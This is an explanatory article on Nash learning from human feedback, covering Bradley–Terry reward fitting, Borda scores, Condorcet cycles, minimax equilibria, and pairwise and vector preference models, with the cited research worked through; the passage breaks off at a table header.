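# Nash learning from human feedback, von Neumann winners and maximal lotteries

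## How does training on human preferences usually work?

Nash learning from human feedback is a method for training a language model on people's preferences between its answers. It treats those preferences as the payoffs of a two-player game and moves the model toward the game's equilibrium. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, call that equilibrium a maximal lottery, and machine learning researchers call it a von Neumann winner. The method is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on preferences, which first reduces the preferences to a single score for each answer.

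Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, so a pretrained model may well continue a question with more questions. Developers want helpful, accurate and polite answers, but nobody has a formula for those qualities that a training program could maximize. People can still judge answers, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that such judgments are much easier to provide than demonstrations of good behavior, and the judge need not be able to do the task well.

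RLHF has three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on example answers so that it replies to requests. Next, they collect human comparisons of its replies and fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still teaches it. By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer process that also included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and distillation from specialized teacher models. Developers also rarely go through the steps just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating both the preference data and the reward model.

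### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A language model takes a prompt x and returns a response y. It draws its words at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy π, which assigns to each prompt a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses. Most of what follows concerns a single prompt, so the formulas omit x.

The raw data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 of them. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another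 72.6% of the time. The disagreements presumably reflect both carelessness and real differences in taste, and it is impossible to tell which from a single comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues also state that the model learned the tastes of the labelers and of the researchers who instructed them.

Because people disagree, it is convenient to describe their preferences by shares. The population preference P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers y to y′. The majority margin is P(y ≻ y′) minus P(y′ ≻ y). If 60 people in 100 prefer y and the other 40 prefer y′, the population preference is 0.6 and the majority margin is 0.2. Neither number measures how strongly people feel, so a person who finds y slightly better worded counts as much as a person who finds y′ useless.

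### Fitting a score

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives every response a score r(y) and assumes that

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

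Under the formula, the odds from separate comparisons multiply. If people favor A over B by two to one and B over C by three to one, they must favor A over C by six to one. Other formulas of this kind also give each response one number, such as the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that the fits tend to be very similar in practice.

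Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Write y⁺ for the response that the person chose and y⁻ for the one that lost. Training then minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

which is large when the loser has the higher score. The reward model is itself a language model with a numerical output, so it can also score responses that no person has seen. To test how well this works across people, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers in their training data. Those figures look low until one recalls that the labelers themselves agreed only about 73% of the time.

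### Maximizing the score without drifting too far

In the last step the policy changes so as to earn a higher score. Maximizing the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those that people compared, and an optimizer is good at finding the places where it is wrong. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler), a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities depart from those of a reference policy μ, normally the model as it stood before preference training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

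E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ μ), where KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / μ(y)).

The expression averages the score over responses drawn from π, and the number β sets the strength of the penalty for a departure. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty also preserves some variety in the responses, whereas maximizing the score alone would collapse them onto a single high-scoring answer.

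The problem has an exact solution,

π\*(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. Solve this equation for r(y), put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The KL term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A small error in the scores can therefore cause a very large shift in behavior when the penalty is weak. Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real language model, so developers approximate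 the solution with reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They write the score in terms of the policy, as r(y) = β log(π(y) / μ(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z cancels because the formula depends only on score differences. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons, without reinforcement learning, but DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

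### What the score measures when people disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about people that may be false, but developers can fit scores with it anyway. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the responses it is compared with, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores, whether or not the formula describes the population correctly.

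*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why in a few lines. At the best fit, changing any single response's reward cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. This means that each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted average rises with the response's reward along the same curve for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

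For example, suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. Then 60% prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. That makes A the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. But B has a higher Borda score, 0.7 compared with 0.6 for A, because it loses only narrowly to A and everyone prefers it to C. If all pairs are compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for B, about −0.31 for A and about −1.55 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, although 60% do.

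This is not obviously a mistake, since two of the five people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability, with the familiar complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The role of C is harder to defend. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come out ahead of B, even though no one's opinion of A or B would have changed.

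The identity with Borda scores holds in an idealized setting with unlimited data, a free choice of score for every response, and comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that it can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. A real reward model is also one network that scores all responses to all prompts, so adjusting one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that in simple linear reward models, this coupling can make the fitted model give a lower score to a response that every annotator prefers over the alternative. The Borda identity is therefore best read as describing the goal of reward fitting.

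### Majorities that run in a circle

In the five-person example a Condorcet winner existed and the fitted score passed it over. Sometimes there is none to find. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job abroad. Response A gives a firm recommendation, response B lists the considerations, and response C asks the user some questions first. Three people judge them:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
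|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Whichever response the model gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same other response. This is a Condorcet cycle, a set of responses in which a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, with a majority also preferring the last to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this in 1785.

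No score can represent these majorities, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. All three responses have a Borda score of one half, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives them the same reward and predicts an even split on each pair, though people divide two to one. Training on that reward leaves the reference policy unchanged.

A small change in the population also breaks the tie. If a few people who share Ana's ranking join a large population split evenly among the three rankings, A's score becomes slightly higher than the others. A policy that maximizes the score with no KL penalty will then give A every time, though nearly two thirds of the population prefer C to A. If the added people shared Ben's ranking instead, the policy would always give B. How often real raters produce cycles has to be measured, but cycles can occur even when each person's preferences are consistent.

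### Games in which no single choice is safe

Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure and is a simple example of a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, each player chooses an action without seeing the other's choice, and whatever one player gains the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

A player who always chooses the same action is using a pure strategy. In rock paper scissors, an opponent can beat any pure strategy every round, for example by playing paper against a player who always chooses rock. A player can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, which the mathematician John Nash described in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) as a probability distribution over the pure strategies. Suppose a player chooses each action with probability one third. Against rock, the player draws with rock, wins with paper and loses with scissors,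 for an average payoff of zero. The same holds against paper and scissors, and hence against any mixture of the three. An opponent can exploit any other distribution. If the player chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper gains a quarter of a point per round on average.

When both players mix evenly, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. That condition defines a Nash equilibrium. For finite zero-sum games, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Let M be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let p and q be the two players' mixed strategies. The theorem states that

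max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq.

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows p and plays the best response to it. The right side is the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold the first player to. With only pure strategies, rock-paper-scissors gives −1 on the left and 1 on the right, because whoever reveals an action first loses. With mixed strategies, both sides are zero, as they are in any symmetric game, where the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs.

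The equilibrium depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as on which action beats which, so it need not be an even mixture. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Paper's share grows because the larger payoff tempts opponents to play rock, which paper beats. The disagreement among Ana, Ben and Chloe is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the actions are responses and the payoffs are majority margins of one third. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to solve games of this kind.

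## Are collective preferences over responses intransitive?

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have transitive preferences, but their majority preferences form a cycle. How often this happens with real raters matters for Nash learning because, if there are no cycles and no ties, one response beats every other by majority, and the equilibrium is to give that response every time.

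A cycle in preference data can have different causes. Consistent people may disagree in the way Ana, Ben and Chloe do, and then more data will not remove the cycle. Individuals may also be inconsistent, out of carelessness or because they weigh different things in different comparisons. Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and then a cycle may only reflect the judge's mistakes. Training toward the equilibrium would then fit the policy to those mistakes.

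### How consistent people produce cycles

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a population in which everyone has Ana's, Ben's or Chloe's ranking. Everyone outside Ben's group prefers A to B, so a majority prefers A to B if Ben's group is less than half of the population. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the majority preferences form a cycle whenever each group is less than half of the population.

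If every rater has a consistent ranking, the weakest majority in a cycle of three cannot exceed two thirds. Each rater agrees with at most two of the three comparisons, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%. If all three majorities were 80%, some of the raters would have to be inconsistent.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a score can represent a group's majority preferences. They require only that y score higher than y′ whenever a majority prefers y to y′. Assuming no ties, they prove that such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out a score. For the converse, they show that the responses can always be ordered so that each beats the next by majority. If there is no cycle, each response also beats every later one, because a later response that beat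 an earlier one would create a cycle. Scores that decrease along this order therefore meet the requirement. This representation is weak, since the scores give the winner of each comparison but not the size of the majority.

Liu and colleagues also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and when Liu and colleagues drew the population share of each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

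A cycle is more likely with more responses because there are more triples that could form one. Suppose first that each labeler picks a ranking completely at random, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. With three labelers, a given triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18. We can divide n responses into ⌊n/3⌋ separate triples, whose outcomes are independent, so the probability of no cycle is at most (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. This bound is 15% for 100 responses and 0.3% for 300.

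Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. If all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers A and B, and there are at least three labelers, then

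P(some cycle exists) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on A, B and the number of labelers m. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training cannot fully capture human preferences.

### How far the result reaches

The Luce model is an odd setting for that conclusion. Under it, a random labeler ranks i above j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. If the weights all differ, the population has no cycles, and one score per response describes its pairwise preferences exactly. The cycles come from the noise in sampling only a handful of labelers from that population.

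The noise disappears as labelers are added. Suppose one response has twice the weight of another, so that two thirds of people prefer it. A majority of three randomly drawn labelers will favor the worse response 26% of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so less than once in a thousand. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the number of labelers grows. Liu and colleagues instead fix the number of labelers and let the number of responses grow. Their proof relies on a given triple forming a cycle with probability at least (A²/6B²)ᵐ. For 40 labelers, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, and weights that differ by at most a factor of two, that bound is about 10⁻⁵⁵. The true probability may be far higher, but the guarantee weakens quickly as labelers are added. Liu and colleagues do not settle what happens when the numbers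 of labelers and responses both grow.

Under impartial culture, the probability that a given triple of responses forms a majority cycle rises with the number of labelers, from 5.6% with three to 8.8% in the limit. But the margins shrink, because the underlying population splits evenly on every pair and chance decides each majority. With a million labelers, a typical majority margin would be about a tenth of a percentage point, too small to matter to anyone choosing a response.

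Near-duplicate responses raise a different problem. The Luce model is equivalent to giving each labeler an independent random number for every response and ranking the responses by those numbers. Under the model, a labeler who loves an essay forms an independent opinion of the same essay with one comma moved, but real opinions of the two versions would be almost identical. A language model can write a huge number of responses, but most are variants of one another, and the relevant n is the number of responses that people judge differently. Cycles may well occur among the variants if raters choose between them arbitrarily, but users would hardly care which variant they got.

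Correlated tastes can rule out cycles. Suppose that responses differ only in length, and that each rater likes a response less the further it is from that rater's ideal length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the favorite response of the rater with the median ideal then beats every other response. The median rater and everyone with a shorter ideal prefer it to any longer response, and the median rater and everyone with a longer ideal prefer it to any shorter one. A cycle requires people to disagree about more than one thing, such as whether an answer should be brief, thorough or cautious.

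### What people do

The classic evidence that individuals can have intransitive preferences is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered Harvard students pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighboring gambles seemed to have about the same odds, so participants tended to choose the bigger prize. The difference in odds between the two ends was obvious, so there they tended to choose the better odds, which made their preferences form a cycle. A second experiment, on choosing among college applicants, gave similar results.

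Tversky had selected eight of 18 students for the gambling experiment because their choices in a preliminary session tended to form cycles. The results therefore show that individual cycles can happen, but give little indication of how common they are. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober ran a similar experiment and found that nearly all of their participants' choices could be explained by rankings that shift from one moment to the next but are each transitive. The question is still open, and Pásztor and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and others as evidence of intransitive human choices.

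For groups, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that documents a Condorcet cycle in a large electorate. Counts of such cycles among language model responses are hard to find, largely because the usual datasets can't be used to detect them. Finding a cycle requires several people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses, and a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, a user sees only two responses to a prompt and votes for one.

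A larger dataset does not help detect cycles if its preferences come from vote totals. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of them must come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, because the other two sources had only about 50,000 comparisons between them. In SHP-2, one comment is preferred to another if it has more net votes despite being posted later. Each comment has a single vote total, so the recorded preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' collective preferences do.

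Data cleaning can also remove cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for curating preference data, says that cycles typically arise from near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of annotators. One step of its pipeline keeps only comparisons that agree with a trusted reward model. The remaining comparisons follow that model's scores, so they cannot form a cycle.

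*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that human answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, fit a mixture of three noisy rankings. A ranking that favors protecting children and pregnant women accounts for 59% of comparisons, and one that favors protecting people of high status accounts for 26%. If 59% of people shared exactly the same ranking, every majority preference would match it, so there would be no cycle. Real groups are less uniform than that, but deep moral disagreement need not produce cycles.

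### What automated judges do

There are far more measurements of language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares different models' answers to the same instruction. For each set of three models, they showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders, averaged the verdicts for each pair, and counted the instructions on which the three results were not transitive. These made up between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, depending on which three models were compared, and between 20.9% and 22.9% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

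A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo does not do much better. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its verdicts. Both judges are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better, since *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found intransitivity to be common and worse with weaker judges.

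Sensitivity to order only partly explains the cycles. GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its verdict. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model applies different criteria to different pairs, much as Tversky's students did. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, including some from 2026, on a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the condition requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A over C only 60% of the time would violate the condition without creating a cycle. Each model compared 50 items on each of four tasks, with varied wording and with each pair presented in both orders. Violations exceeded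 what random noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. Some violations were full cycles. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Two of the tasks had right answers, which helps separate mistakes from values. When asked which of two cities is larger, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it switched between rankings, with Denver third in some and 41st in another, which is plainly confusion. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess violations on city populations (0.02 percentage points on average) but many on the moral dilemmas (8.6 points). Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings, learned from many authors and annotators, and uses different ones for different answers. A mixture of rankings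 usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. If this proposal is right, some of a judge's cycles come from disagreement among people.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method that treats such cycles as a sign of unreliable judgments and filters them out. The paper acknowledges that this may discard valid preferences when the intransitivity is genuine.

### Cycles at the top

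Most cycles don't affect the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth response every time. More generally, they prove that without ties the equilibrium uses only responses in the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat everything outside it. A cycle therefore affects the equilibrium only if it is at the top, which means that there is no Condorcet winner.

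Under the Luce model, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but much more slowly than cycles become certain. With m labelers and n responses, the probability that one exists falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers that is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the probability. This happens even if one response is a clear favorite, because a challenger beats it if just two of the three labelers prefer the challenger, and among thousands of challengers there will probably be one that two labelers prefer. As before, the result depends on having few labelers relative to the number of responses.

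Comparisons of whole models usually have a clear winner. In the Chatbot Arena votes analyzed in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), people preferred GPT-4 to each of the other selected models, although the models did not form a complete order. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over instructions and both orders of presenting the answers. But averaging over prompts can hide cycles on individual ones, and Nash learning treats each prompt as a separate game.

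Cycles among the best responses to a prompt are quite plausible, because those responses are likely to be close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 8.5% of instructions when the three models were of similar quality, compared with 4.0% when they were far apart. But cycles among close responses are also weak. If every majority in a cycle of three is 52%, a policy that always gives one of those responses loses to another of them by only 52 to 48. In the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe, it loses by two to one. With consistent raters, that is the largest possible loss in a cycle of three, provided the developer picks the response that loses by the least.

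## How can preferences be modelled without a single score?

A pairwise preference model can represent a Condorcet cycle, which no assignment of scores can do. It takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and outputs an estimate of the population preference P(y ≻ y′). For the disagreement among Ana, Ben and Chloe, it could output 2/3 for each of A over B, B over C and C over A, because its outputs don't have to be consistent with a ranking.

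Developers can train such a model on the same comparisons as a reward model. Training minimizes the average of −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻), where y⁺ is the response the person chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and P is the model's output. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer y to y′ and the model outputs p for that pair. The total loss on the pair is −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore outputs the population preference, with no assumption about how people choose.

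### Language models as judges

The most direct design is a language model that reads both responses and picks one. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or fine-tune one on human comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, did both for summaries of Reddit posts. They told the model it was an expert rater, gave it a post and two summaries, and asked it to pick one by answering 1 or 2. They used the logistic function to convert the model's raw output for one arbitrarily chosen token into a preference probability, then fine-tuned the model on 92,820 human comparisons.

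A judge of this kind should be antisymmetric, which means that

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y).

If 60% of people prefer y to y′, then 40% prefer y′ to y, whichever response comes first. But a language model processes text from left to right, so it processes only the second response with the other as context, and swapping them can change its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that shuffling the order during training reduces this position bias but leaves the outputs highly asymmetric.

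The bias is large in many judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers failed to reverse the verdict on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, found an average error of 31.4% across eight judges, with a low of 24.4%.

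These errors can change the equilibrium. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, treat a learned model as a distortion of the true preferences and ask which distortions are harmless. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is still to give it every time, provided the model gets the direction of every majority right and assigns one half to a response compared with itself. The probabilities can otherwise be wrong by any amount. If there is no Condorcet winner, the model needs more than correct majorities. For distortions that are continuous at one half, Shi and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is certain to stay within the Smith set only if the model is also antisymmetric. They add that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this.

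For example, suppose that A, B and C form a cycle in which every majority is two thirds, and that a fourth response, D, loses to each of them by 48 to 52. Suppose also that the judge is biased against whichever response comes first. For pairs in the cycle, it outputs 0.60 when the winner comes first and 0.20 when the loser does. When D comes first against any of the others, it outputs 0.45. Against an opponent who mixes A, B and C evenly, each of those three averages (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.43. D scores at least 0.45 against any opponent, so the first player's best policy is to give D every time. D is the only response outside the Smith set, and the policy always gives it even though the judge identifies every majority correctly.

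Asking the judge in both orders, as Xu and colleagues did, solves the problem. The average

½ [P(y ≻ y′) + 1 − P(y′ ≻ y)]

is antisymmetric whatever the judge outputs, though it doubles the cost. If the verdict flips with the order, the average is a tie. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), such flips occur mostly when the two texts are close in quality, so a tie is often a fair estimate. It may hide a genuine majority of 52%, but a policy loses little by ignoring a majority that small.

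### Responses as vectors

A different design makes antisymmetry automatic. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model reads one response at a time, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector v(y) in place of a single number. It then compares two vectors through the formula

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y, y′)), where s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ R v(y′).

The matrix R is skew-symmetric, so flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. Swapping the responses therefore turns s into −s, so the two probabilities add up to one. With two-dimensional vectors, s = v₂v₁′ − v₁v₂′. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where every vector has the form (1, r(y)), which gives s = r(y) − r(y′).

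Zhang and colleagues give every vector length 1 and let the network choose a scale λ for each prompt. A two-dimensional vector is then a point on a circle at some angle θ, and the comparison becomes

s(y, y′) = λ sin(θ(y) − θ(y′)).

A response beats those less than half a turn behind it. To represent a cycle, we can space three responses evenly around the circle:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
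| A | 240° | (−0.50, −0.87) |
| B | 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| C | 0° | (1, 0) |

A is 120° ahead of B, and B is 120° ahead of C. C is 120° ahead of A, because 0° and 360° are the same angle. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so with λ = 0.8 each comparison has s = 0.69. The logistic function turns that into 2/3, the same as the majority in the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe.

Two dimensions cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C. On the circle, those three would have to lie within the half-turn behind D, but responses within a half-turn of one another are ranked by angle and cannot form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four dimensions can represent some cycles together with a response that beats every member, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles cannot be represented together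 with such a response. This matters because D is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium should give it every time. Zhang and colleagues show that 2n dimensions can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores for n responses, but their trained models used between two and eight dimensions.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to add an ordinary score back in:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ R v(y′).

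In the example, the vector part never exceeds 0.8, so D beats all the others if its score is more than 0.8 higher than theirs. This split into a ranking and a cycle is always possible. If f(y) is the average of s(y, y′) over all y′, the differences f(y) − f(y′) form the ranking, and the remainder averages to zero for every response, as in rock-paper-scissors. The trained model separates the two less cleanly because its vectors did not average to zero, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

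*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics to economic theories, older than language models, that replaced utility with a skew-symmetric function of two options in order to allow cycles. Theorists now use a related version, the generalized bilinear preference model, in which P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)). Here φ(y) is a known list of features, Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix, and μ is an increasing function such as the logistic, with μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who estimates Θ and computes the equilibrium from the estimate. If the game includes a suitable penalty, such as the KL penalty, the resulting policy's exploitability in that game is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. The bound loosens as the penalty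 weakens.

Models that can represent cycles are harder to fit. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no parametric model that allows cycles has this property. The proof is short for a model that gives each item its own parameters. Suppose that log P is concave and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above one half. Averaging the parameters over the three comparisons puts the same average item on both sides. By concavity, that item would beat itself with probability above one half, which is impossible because the probability must be exactly one half. This matters less in practice, because a reward model built on a neural network does not have a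 concave log-likelihood either.

### Dependence on the sampled responses

Even without a cycle, fitted scores depend on which responses the developers compare. In the earlier example, where three people rank A above B above C and two rank B above C above A, leaving out C put A ahead of B. How often C appears also matters. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison from the same policy, and C makes up a share c of the draws. A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's against A or B, and 40 points lower against C. A therefore has the higher average win rate, and so the higher fitted score, only if 0.1(1 − c) > 0.4c, which means c must be below 20%. A slight increase in c can therefore reverse the order of A and B.

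Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. If the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores do not reproduce the true preferences exactly, then sampling the same responses in different proportions gives different scores. The best-fitting scores correctly predict each response's average win rate against the samples. So if the prediction for y against y′ is wrong, errors in the predictions for y against other responses must cancel it out. If the developers then sample y′ more often and everything else proportionally less, the errors no longer cancel, and the old scores are no longer the best fit.

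An ideal pairwise model does not have this problem. Sampling a pair more often gives it more weight in the total loss, but the loss on that pair is still lowest at the true population preference. In the example, the model would output 0.6 for A over B whatever the share of C. This matters when developers alternate between training the policy and collecting new comparisons, because each new policy produces a different mix of responses. Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model has to be relearned from scratch each time, whereas a pairwise model can be kept and extended with new data.

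With finite data, the advantage is smaller. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a learned pairwise model is more accurate where it has more comparisons, so it too depends on how the comparisons were sampled. A hundred responses to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, and it takes roughly 100 judgments to estimate the population's preference on one pair to within about 10 percentage points. Real datasets usually have one judgment per pair, so the model has to generalize from similar pairs.

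A score needs far less data than a pairwise model with no such structure, since comparisons of A with B and of B with C already imply a prediction for A against C. That prediction may be wrong, but the unstructured model cannot make one from those comparisons. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) similarly notes that developers can estimate win rates without the Bradley–Terry assumption, but only where the data cover the relevant pairs. Vector models are a compromise. With six dimensions, a hundred responses need 600 numbers, compared with 100 for scores and 4,950 for a full table. But a vector model with too few dimensions cannot represent every preference exactly, and its fit can then depend on the sampling for the same reason that fitted scores do.

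### Accuracy and cost

Researchers usually compare the two kinds of model by counting how often they pick the response that people, or the makers of a benchmark, consider better. Munos and colleagues tested a judge model that takes both summaries as input. The other pairwise models in the table are vector models, at the best-performing size the researchers tried.

| Source | Test | Base model | Single score | Pairwise model |
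|---|---|---|---|---|
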